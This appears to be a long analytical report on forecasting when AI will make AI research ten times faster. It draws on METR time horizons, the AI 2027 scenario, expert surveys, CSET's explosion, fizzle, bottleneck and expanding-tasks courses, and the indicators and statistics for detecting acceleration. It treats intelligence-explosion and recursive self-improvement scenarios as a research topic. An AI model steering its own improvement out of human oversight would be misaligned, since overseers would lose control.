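The simplest method is to extend a trend in what AI can do, usually METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of software tasks and measures each task's length by the average time of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

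METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives a shorter doubling time of four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and three months for those released in 2025 alone. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.5 months. But part of this speedup came from changes to the test. When METR (2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

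The newest models are hard to measure. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

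The table extends the trend from 12 hours in February 2026, counting a working month as 167 hours.

| Length of task | Date if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Date if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| Six months | Late 2029 | Spring 2028 |
| One year | Mid-2030 | Summer 2028 |

Errors in the time horizons affect the estimated date less than errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but with a doubling time of four months, that would move the date by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

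Increasing AI's time horizon by the same multiple is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks become barely harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but steadily harder with each doubling after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Extrapolating to six-month tasks assumes that this steady rise in difficulty continues far beyond the lengths METR could measure reliably.

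The hardest step is converting task length into research speed. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that AI companies would do research about twice as fast with a six-month horizon, which models would reach in early 2028 at the current pace. But METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026. If horizons kept doubling every four months after February, they would have reached about 48 hours by October, a little over a working week. Unreleased models are ahead of public ones, but even if their horizons were twice as long, the six-month guess would be about ten times too high. The threshold for a tenfold gain is at least as uncertain.

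The estimated date also depends on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmarks and work at OpenAI is much larger, though Naam measured it differently. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or about 20 months. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, forecasters cannot use the benchmark trend to estimate a date for research at all.

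### Models with a feedback loop

A straight extrapolation leaves out AI's effect on its own development. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) included this effect in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's predictions and found that the quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later revised this figure to 75 per cent. The scenario's events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65 per cent, or from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75 per cent.

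The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now uses a simulation. It starts with a milestone called the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters estimate how capable AI must be to reach that milestone. The simulation then uses coding labour, experiment compute and "research taste" (the ability to choose worthwhile experiments) to calculate how fast algorithms improve. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which automate more of the coding and choose better experiments, and the calculation repeats.

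The forecasters first used time horizons to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Together with shorter estimates of the doubling time, it moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

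By August the team gave more weight to coding uplift, because it seemed easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what its time horizon would be. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of one means that AI gives no help. If U is today's uplift and d is the doubling time, then:

time until tenfold uplift = d × log₂(9 / (U − 1))

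Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. These estimates imply a tenfold coding uplift in December 2027 and the Automated Coder in about May 2028. The table applies the same formula to other estimates, although Greenblatt's covers all research labour and the Anthropic poll's covers productivity in general.

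| Starting estimate | Tenfold if d = 3.5 months | Tenfold if d = 5 months | Tenfold if d = 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 1.55 in April 2026 | June 2027 | December 2027 | August 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, 2 in August 2026 | July 2027 | December 2027 | April 2029 |
| Anthropic's staff, 4 in March 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 | July 2027 |

The staff's own estimates rose from 4 in March to about 12 in the autumn, which implies a doubling time of about four months. If those estimates are right, the tenfold gain in labour has already happened. Someone who starts from Greenblatt's figure and expects slower growth would put the gain three years later.

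### The dates after METR's report

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates again after METR's findings at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive forecast.

They now focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is closer to a tenfold gain than the Automated Coder is, since Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that fully automating research would speed up software progress about eightfold. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of estimating when it will be reached.

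| What they extend or simulate | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent linear rise in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| The automation levels of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| The rising uplift gained from each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |
| The full simulation, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

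All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them rely on data from one company, so an error in METR's estimate or in the staff's reports would affect several dates at once. The February date comes from the few simulated histories that matched the observation. The model gave that observation less than a 4 per cent chance, so its structure may be wrong, and those histories may not predict what comes next. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They call their search for the model's mistake highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

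The same results show how much the choice of measure matters. Taken together, the quantitative measures the authors track were still behind the *AI 2027* scenario this summer, but the authors estimate that AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of it. That effect is the measure most relevant to a tenfold gain, but also the least certain.

### Asking panels of experts

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines outperforming humans at every task, was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the two milestones in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, and say the second also requires companies to put the machines to use. But 69 years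 would be a very long time to adopt machines that already outperform people at everything, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects can shift the date for the same milestone by ten to 15 years.

Neither question is about the speed of research. Machines that outperform people at every task could do research too, so a consistent respondent would expect automated research by 2047 at the latest. The wording effects suggest that many respondents were not consistent.

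The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecasts measurable outcomes, such as a benchmark score by a particular date. Its members include AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares their forecasts with what happened. Most expected the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, but they also expected slower progress than occurred.

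These questions have clear answers, so they can show which forecasters deserve more trust. But a forecaster who correctly predicts AI's time horizon still has to estimate how much AI with that time horizon speeds up research.

### Forecasting by judgement

Some forecasters combine the evidence by judgment. In April, Greenblatt's median for the Automated Coder was four years away, or spring 2030. He said he would shorten this to about 1.3 years, or summer 2027, if the fourfold uplift reported from Mythos Preview was a true serial labour acceleration. His median for "AI R&D parity" would fall from five years away to 2.5. He would make these changes almost entirely because he had learned that AI was further along than he had thought, rather than because he expected faster progress afterwards.

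Such a forecast is useful because the forecaster states in advance what evidence would change it. Under the rule in Redwood Research's April piece, a fourfold labour acceleration makes overall progress 1.75 times faster. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's report, so if they and METR are right, the case Greenblatt described has nearly happened.

Cotra defines three milestones for AI in a field. AI reaches adequacy when it can make at least some progress without human help, parity when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed progress up. Farm machinery has greatly raised harvests without reaching even adequacy, because tractors do nothing unless people operate them.

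A tenfold gain can therefore come before adequacy. Suppose a company makes 100 improvements a year with both people and AI, ten with people alone and none with AI alone. AI has raised its output tenfold, but the company still needs its researchers. Earlier in 2026, Cotra thought AI research might already have reached adequacy and, if not, expected it to do so within a couple of years. She expected parity to take another couple of years and supremacy at most one more.

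In November, Cotra extrapolated a much faster timeline. If researchers now do a year's work in about a month, and the better models they build speed them up further, superintelligence could arrive within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and says it depends on the acceleration compounding, which requires returns to research above 1. Cotra had not seen the unredacted METR report and considers the underlying estimate of tenfold labour very uncertain.

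Other people who have studied the same evidence disagree about the dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030, partly because AI has advanced quickly in fields where computers can check the answers.

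In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discuss whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50 per cent likely and Erdil about 20 per cent, which they agree is not a huge difference. Their longer-range expectations are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

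### The view that organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the date will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, rather than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

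METR's November tests support the point about open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

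Weak judgement has not prevented a large gain so far, since METR thinks Anthropic's progress has doubled while AI still mostly helps people, but it could prevent a tenfold one. If choosing research directions takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI cannot help with it, then by Amdahl's law their work would speed up less than tenfold, however fast AI made the rest. The argument about organisations seems stronger for hospitals and universities than for AI companies, which have already rebuilt much of their work around agents. Kokotajlo could therefore be roughly right about AI research even if most other fields take decades longer.

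Todd's comparison also gives this view some support. Forecasters underestimated the benchmarks and the revenue, but most correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most recent forecasts about AI research were too slow.

| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel: 80 per cent horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | 2025 | Reached in April 2026 |
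| Cotra: 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Already about 12 hours in February |
| *METR Time Horizons*: slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | Early 2026 | Still on the faster trend in October, according to Todd |
| Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Reported in November 2026 | About 2 times at Anthropic, according to METR |
| AI Futures Project: under 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | August 2026 | About 1.7 times, inferred from METR's report |

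These five misses are related, because each forecaster had to decide whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and those who expected it to fade all made the same mistake. Whether the last two were misses also depends on METR's estimate. Mowshowitz reports the range Greenblatt expected, and the top of that range is the lowest speed-up that would not have surprised METR. If the true speed-up was 1.3, Greenblatt was right.

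Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In early 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress was probably faster than the historical rate, but not by much. Anyone who responded to that mistake by expecting slower progress would have greatly underestimated progress in 2026.

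Company leaders have been too optimistic, though Todd finds the error was small. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, turned this into a testable prediction and judged it unlikely to come true.

In an online discussion in January 2025, one participant gave about a 20 per cent chance that, by January 2027, AI would make researchers at an AI company as productive as if they worked ten times faster without advanced AI. This measure of productivity is almost exactly serial labour acceleration. The forecast also required AI to do the vast majority of a research engineer's job. Another participant replied that AI might at most double the speed of research, because large experiments and good judgement were the real bottlenecks.

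With a month to go, both could still be right. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is compatible with the sceptic's limit on overall progress and, by Cotra's calculation, with a tenfold increase in labour. The condition about engineers looks doubtful at OpenAI, where agents fail at three quarters of complex programming tasks for inference. Anthropic could test the tenfold claim by asking managers who understand the definition how large a speed-up would make up for losing AI. It could also randomly vary how much AI labour each team gets, as Cunningham and colleagues proposed.

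## Which signs could come before the change

Forecasters could rely less on judgement if some measurement reliably changed before research sped up tenfold. Economists call such a measurement a leading indicator, as opposed to a lagging indicator, which changes only afterwards. In housing, for example, the number of building permits is a leading indicator and the number of finished homes is a lagging one.

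AI research may have no leading indicator that can settle in time whether the change is coming. The fullest case for this view comes from a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. Toner and colleagues concluded in their January 2026 report on the workshop that it may be difficult "to either detect or rule out" an intelligence explosion in advance.

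### Four courses

Toner and colleagues describe four courses that the automation of AI research could take.

- In an explosion, AI does more and more of the work. At first it may raise productivity by only 20 per cent, but the gain then grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, because faster progress soon removes whatever still holds it back.
- In a fizzle, AI also does more and more of the work, but the research yields too little to keep the improvements coming, and AI's capabilities level off early.
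- With a bottleneck, AI takes over some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but not others, such as inventing a new research programme or operating a data centre. By Amdahl's law, the activities left to people limit the pace.
- With an expanding set of tasks, AI takes over the old tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, and people remain central to it.

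An explosion would make research more than ten times as productive, and an expanding set of tasks might do the same. A bottleneck would allow a tenfold gain only if the work left to people used to take less than a tenth of their time. Even in a fizzle, productivity could jump by a large amount when AI first takes over.

### Why the data might not settle it

CSET's argument has three premises. Early data look much the same on all four courses, people on each side can explain away data that seem to contradict their view, and the most informative data come last.

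The courses look alike at first, since on all of them AI does a growing share of the work and researchers get more done. Even a doubling of researchers' speed might not distinguish them. In one pessimistic scenario from January 2025, AI makes AI researchers twice as fast but has had no dramatic effect on the world by 2035.

Larger gains do rule out any limit on progress that they exceed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled that the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse must be wrong, because extra labour produced the speed-up before compute became a bottleneck. Compute could still become one later, which he always considered more plausible. The economic estimates he had examined in 2025 implied limits on software progress ranging from twofold to a hundredfold. Under Greenblatt's rule,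 doubling overall progress requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, so METR's finding excludes only the lowest of those limits.

Even this holds only if extra labour caused the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Suppose labour and experiment compute both grew 2.5-fold beyond their old trends. Under Greenblatt's rule, software progress would be 2.5 times as fast and overall progress would double. Without the extra compute, overall progress would be only 1.44 times as fast, so AI's help to researchers would account for 44 per cent of the acceleration instead of METR's 80 per cent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. METR's and Tadepalli's explanations of the same doubling therefore have very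 different implications for what happens next.

The second premise is that people can explain away contrary evidence. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools. If AI automates more tasks each year, the first person can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check, and that AI is only approaching its next obstacle.

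These replies are reasonable, but each implies a prediction. If poor tools were the problem, models should improve quickly once they have better ones. If AI has been automating only the easy tasks, its progress should slow noticeably when it reaches the harder ones. People can learn more from such predictions if they agree in advance on a deadline and on what the result would mean. Greenblatt did part of this in April, when he stated how a true fourfold labour acceleration would change his forecast. After METR's report, Davidson came to expect full automation considerably sooner, but he became only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. So the second premise is too strong if it means that evidence changes nobody's mind, though the evidence so far has changed Davidson's view of when automation will come more than his view of what course it will take.

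### A ladder of research tasks

The third premise concerns the order in which AI takes over research. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks on a ladder, from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

1. engineering, such as writing and debugging code or managing computers;
2. conducting experiments, including gathering and analysing the data;
3. having ideas, such as proposing experiments and working out what their results imply;
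4. strategy and leadership, such as setting a direction and deciding priorities.

Benchmarks for these tasks should be leading indicators, because a model has to be capable of a task before a company can hand it over. But full automation of research also requires AI to do the tasks at the top, and Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little sign of progress on those until shortly before research is fully automated. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. A realistic benchmark would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these secret, and if they published them, models might train on the answers.

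As a partial substitute, Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. Suppose AI mastered experiments 18 months after engineering, and ideas nine months after that. A forecaster might expect it to master strategy within another nine months. But this forecast would rest on only two intervals, and people could disagree by months about when AI had mastered each rung.

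The 2026 evidence suggests that AI has climbed well up the lower half of the ladder and started on the upper half. At the end of November, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the division of work in its *Technical primer*. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step is an early measurement of the upper rungs, and its models improved on it between November and April.

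OpenAI now gives its models a single score for their ability to help improve AI. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent in July, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The test includes debugging research systems, improving training methods and running machine-learning experiments. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so the score doesn't show what share of the research the model can do, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from engineering and how much from ideas.

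Benchmarks can also stop working when people need them most. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had outgrown most of the company's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore based its judgement of Opus 4.6 mainly on its survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) also criticised the company for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Someone using the ladder could make the same mistake by waiting for AI to master strategy, because a tenfold gain can come before full automation.

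### Signs inside AI companies

Data on how companies use AI aren't artificial the way benchmarks are, but they usually lag because people have to adopt a tool before its use shows up. In March, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, some of which concern how well people oversee AI rather than how fast research goes.

One possible early sign is a change in how researchers spend their time. Software could sort their on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's output. A shift from doing the work to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation, though the software would miss any thinking they do away from their desks.

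Another sign is capital's share of research spending, meaning here the percentage spent on compute. Companies already have the figures, but they are hard to interpret. A company that spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on compute has a capital share of 67 per cent. If it doubles its compute spending to train a larger model, the share rises to 80 per cent without AI doing any more of the research. It would help to know how the compute was used. If a company's own use of its models grows much faster than its customers' use, AI is probably taking on more of its research. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to its coding models is one such sign.

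The number of researchers a company employs could be a misleading sign. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each of them more productive, so a company might keep hiring until late in the process. Toner and colleagues add that if automation comes quickly, AI could sideline employees before the company changes its hiring. A more useful early sign might be a company laying off junior engineers while hiring research scientists, since this would suggest which tasks it expects AI to take over.

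In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton summarise an interview in which Cotra described the signs she would watch. She gives most weight to observed productivity inside AI companies, and wants them to run randomised trials when they introduce new tools to their staff. She also wants to know how much authority companies give AI over higher-level decisions. She cares less about the share of code that AI writes than about the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, with little human involvement at either stage.

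These last two figures can differ widely. Chan and colleagues cite Google as saying early in 2026 that AI generated half of its new code. By November, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), AI was writing over 75 per cent of Google's production code, but only 11.9 per cent of code changes involved little human interaction. A quick rise in that 11.9 per cent would mean that Google's engineers were losing their remaining part in the work, which the 75 per cent figure does not measure.

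The table summarises the main indicators and what was public in late 2026.

| Indicator | Leads or lags | Who could collect it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete | Leads | Independent testers | METR's time horizons, unreliable for the newest models |
| Ability to do messy tasks | Leads | Independent testers | A few small tests |
| Engineering and experiment benchmarks | Leads until models outgrow them | Companies and testers | Many scores, published when companies choose |
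| Tests of ideas and strategy | Leads, perhaps only briefly | Companies, from records of past research | A few results from Anthropic and METR |
| Randomised trials | Measures the current gain | Companies and testers | METR's trials, mostly of programmers |
| Researchers' use of time | Lags | Companies | Some findings from OpenAI |
| Code that AI both writes and reviews | Lags | Companies | A related figure for Google |
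| Uses of compute | Lags | Companies, or outsiders roughly | Scattered figures from OpenAI |
| Capital's share of spending | Lags | Companies | OpenAI's comparison of agent and staff costs |
| Number of researchers | Lags and may mislead | Companies, or outsiders from online profiles | Rough estimates |
| Pace of model improvement | Lags | Companies and auditors | METR's study of Anthropic, heavily redacted |

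A lagging indicator of a small gain can still give warning of a larger one. METR could measure the doubling at Anthropic only after it had begun, but if progress later becomes ten times faster, the measurement will have come before that speedup. Leading indicators give earlier warning, but it is harder to estimate research speed from them, as shown by the guess that a doubling would require AI with six-month time horizons.

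### What would tell the courses apart

The most useful number may be the share of research work that AI still cannot do. By Amdahl's law, cutting this human share from 20 to 10 per cent doubles the maximum speed-up, while cutting it from 60 to 50 per cent raises it by only a fifth. A chart of AI's share would show the same ten-point rise in both cases.

This partly answers a worry that Chan and colleagues raise about their own metrics. If a single human activity were holding up research that AI had otherwise automated, automating it might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. If AI's share rises from 95 to 99 per cent, for example, the change looks trivial, but the human share has fallen by four fifths and the maximum speed-up has risen from 20 times to 100 times. Companies should therefore report the human share and how fast it is shrinking in proportion to its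 size. They would have to measure it precisely, because an estimate of 10 per cent that could be wrong by three points either way implies a maximum speed-up of anywhere from 8 to 14 times.

They would also have to count new work. Suppose a researcher's tasks used to fill a 40-hour week, and AI has cut the human time they need to four hours. If nothing else has changed, the researcher can now do ten times as much research in a week. But suppose what used to be a week's progress now also requires 16 hours of new work that AI cannot do, such as checking results or designing better tests for models. It then takes 20 hours in total, so research is only twice as fast. A company that tracked only the old tasks would report a human share of 10 per cent and wrongly expect a tenfold gain.

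| Observation | Explosion | Fizzle | Bottleneck | Expanding set of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the old tasks | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Stops falling | Falls towards zero |
| New tasks that only people can do | Few, and AI soon learns them | Few | Few | Keep appearing |
| Progress from further research effort | Stays high enough to speed up the next round | Falls too fast to sustain the pace | Depends on the tasks left to people | Depends on people keeping up with new tasks |

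The first row can distinguish a bottleneck from the other possibilities only after the human share has stopped falling, and it can't distinguish those other possibilities from each other. New tasks should show up earlier, because companies can see what their researchers do with the time AI saves. But some of these will be Cadillac tasks, which further progress doesn't require, and only required tasks are evidence for an expanding set of tasks.

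Randomised tests could measure the human share directly. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. If adding a person to the AI no longer improves the results, that task no longer needs people. Comparing AI alone with AI and a person together would avoid a problem in METR's trials, where developers would not work without AI. The result would still apply only to the tasks tested, and tests are hardest to design for strategy.

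Telling an explosion from a fizzle requires data on progress as well as labour. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links, and each could fail for a different reason.

| Link | If it is weak |
|---|---|
| Better models supply more research labour | Important tasks still need people |
| More labour increases total research effort | Experiments lack compute |
| More research effort produces better models | Ideas are getting scarce |

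Davidson thinks recent data show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in labour. He changed his estimate of the second link only a little. He also raised his estimate of the third, because some recent progress came from new training methods, which made improvements easier to find. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of the third link even more, since something else must have caused it.

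If researchers report a growing uplift from AI but model progress stops speeding up, a company can check whether compute or good ideas have become scarce. Suppose it runs 1,000 experiments a month and ten lead to improvements. If AI raises the number of experiments to 3,000 and 30 lead to improvements of the same size, good ideas have not become scarcer. If only 12 do, good ideas are running short. If researchers have 3,000 experiments ready but chips for only 1,000, they lack compute. OpenAI already counts experiments per researcher, so it would mainly need to start measuring how much each experiment contributes.

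Growth in compute can hide a shortage of ideas, because some improvements work better at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. If much of today's progress depends on scale in this way, it could slow sharply once compute stops growing. A company could test for this by giving one team a fixed amount of compute and seeing whether it keeps making discoveries as fast.

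A more direct test would compare successive generations of AI as researchers. Huxiu's September article describes AIDE², an agent that rewrites the software around a language model without changing the model itself. It ran unattended for eight days and found seven improvements, which also helped on tasks it had not seen. But there was no evidence that the improved version was better at finding the next improvement. A developer could check by giving the first and last versions the same budget and the same starting system to improve. If the last version does better, the improvements have to some extent made the agent better at finding more. An explosion would require that advantage to grow faster than the difficulty of finding each further improvement.

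### What outsiders can see

People outside the companies have to rely on more general signs. A January 2025 list, meant to distinguish fast AI progress from slow, includes success at tasks without clear right answers, agents that work for hours in uncontrolled settings, resistance to scams and other tricks, and adoption beyond enthusiasts. It also includes rapidly growing spending on data centres and at least one major breakthrough a year, preferably one that lets AI keep learning from experience. If AI is advancing fast, there should have been major progress on nearly all of these in 2026.

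The result is mixed. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic now work far more hours than the employees, and AI's results in mathematics go well beyond the benchmark scores that the list mentions. But in METR's November tests, models still did badly at open-ended work. People who expected a bottleneck and people who expected an explosion could both find support in this evidence, much as CSET's argument implies. According to the list itself, the most important sign, how much AI speeds up AI research, might be invisible outside the leading companies.

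Companies usually publish benchmark scores only when they release a model. Cotra proposes that they publish the best score of any internal model on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, which could make an acceleration visible. At Anthropic, the scores of unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer.

For more sensitive data, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Cotra doubts that totals would protect anyone, because with so few leading companies, people could guess whose figures were whose. She also thinks a small agency short of technical staff would struggle to interpret the data quickly or raise a credible alarm, and compares this to a pandemic in which only governments could see the case numbers. Toner and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure may lead companies to let their lawyers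 decide what to share and to be less open with officials informally. They suggest giving governments the detailed figures and the public a more general report.

Other sciences might get more warning than AI research does. Toner and colleagues point out that AI able to automate AI research might still need large amounts of data, or slow trial and error, to learn another field. If so, AI companies would speed up well before laboratories in other sciences did. They suggest estimating this delay by measuring how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task, how well training in simulation carries over to real work, and whether automated experiments can supply the data it lacks. If AI needs much less data as AI research speeds up, those laboratories will have less time to prepare.

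## How quickly the data would reveal a change

A doubling in the measured pace of progress could be an early sign of a tenfold gain, but only if people recognise it soon enough. Recognising it takes time because scores are noisy and a few good results in a row can look like the start of a faster trend.

### How long a bend takes to show

Suppose a company's models have been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index, and the pace suddenly rises to 29. The company finishes a new model every two months, and chance moves each score up or down by about 3 points. An analyst who knows the old pace fits a straight line to the models since the change and compares its slope with 15. The slope will be somewhat wrong because of the scatter, and the typical size of this mistake is its standard error:

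standard error = scatter / √(sum of (date − average date)²)

With models at 0, 2, 4 and 6 months, the sum is 0.139 (with time in years) and the standard error is about 8 points a year. The true difference in slope is 14 points a year, only 1.7 times the standard error.

| Time since the change | Height above the old trend | Difference in slope, in standard errors | Chance that the measured difference exceeds two standard errors |
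|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 0.5 | 7% |
| 4 months | 4.7 points | 1.1 | 18% |
| 6 months | 7 points | 1.7 | 40% |
| 8 months | 9.3 points | 2.5 | 68% |
| 10 months | 11.7 points | 3.3 | 89% |
| 12 months | 14 points | 4.1 | 98% |

Researchers often treat an apparent acceleration of two standard errors as convincing, because chance alone produces one that large only about 2 per cent of the time. By that standard, the analyst would probably miss the change at six months and almost certainly detect it at twelve. A threshold of one standard error would give the analyst a 77 per cent chance of detecting the change at six months but, if nothing had changed, a 16 per cent chance of a false alarm.

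Having more models helps less than waiting longer. With a new model every month, the difference at six months would still be only 2.1 standard errors. Smaller changes take longer to confirm, and a rise from 15 to 22 points a year would take a full year to reach two standard errors.

A sudden tenfold change would be obvious from the next model, which would score about 22 points above the old trend. But that model would arrive two months after the change, and by then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in 20 months.

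A gradual change is more likely. The uplift reported by Anthropic's staff grew roughly fourfold in the year to October 2026, and at that rate it would go from 2 to 10 in about 14 months. If the index's trend changed when uplift reached 2, and the analyst needed eight months to confirm the change, there would be about six months of warning before uplift reached 10.

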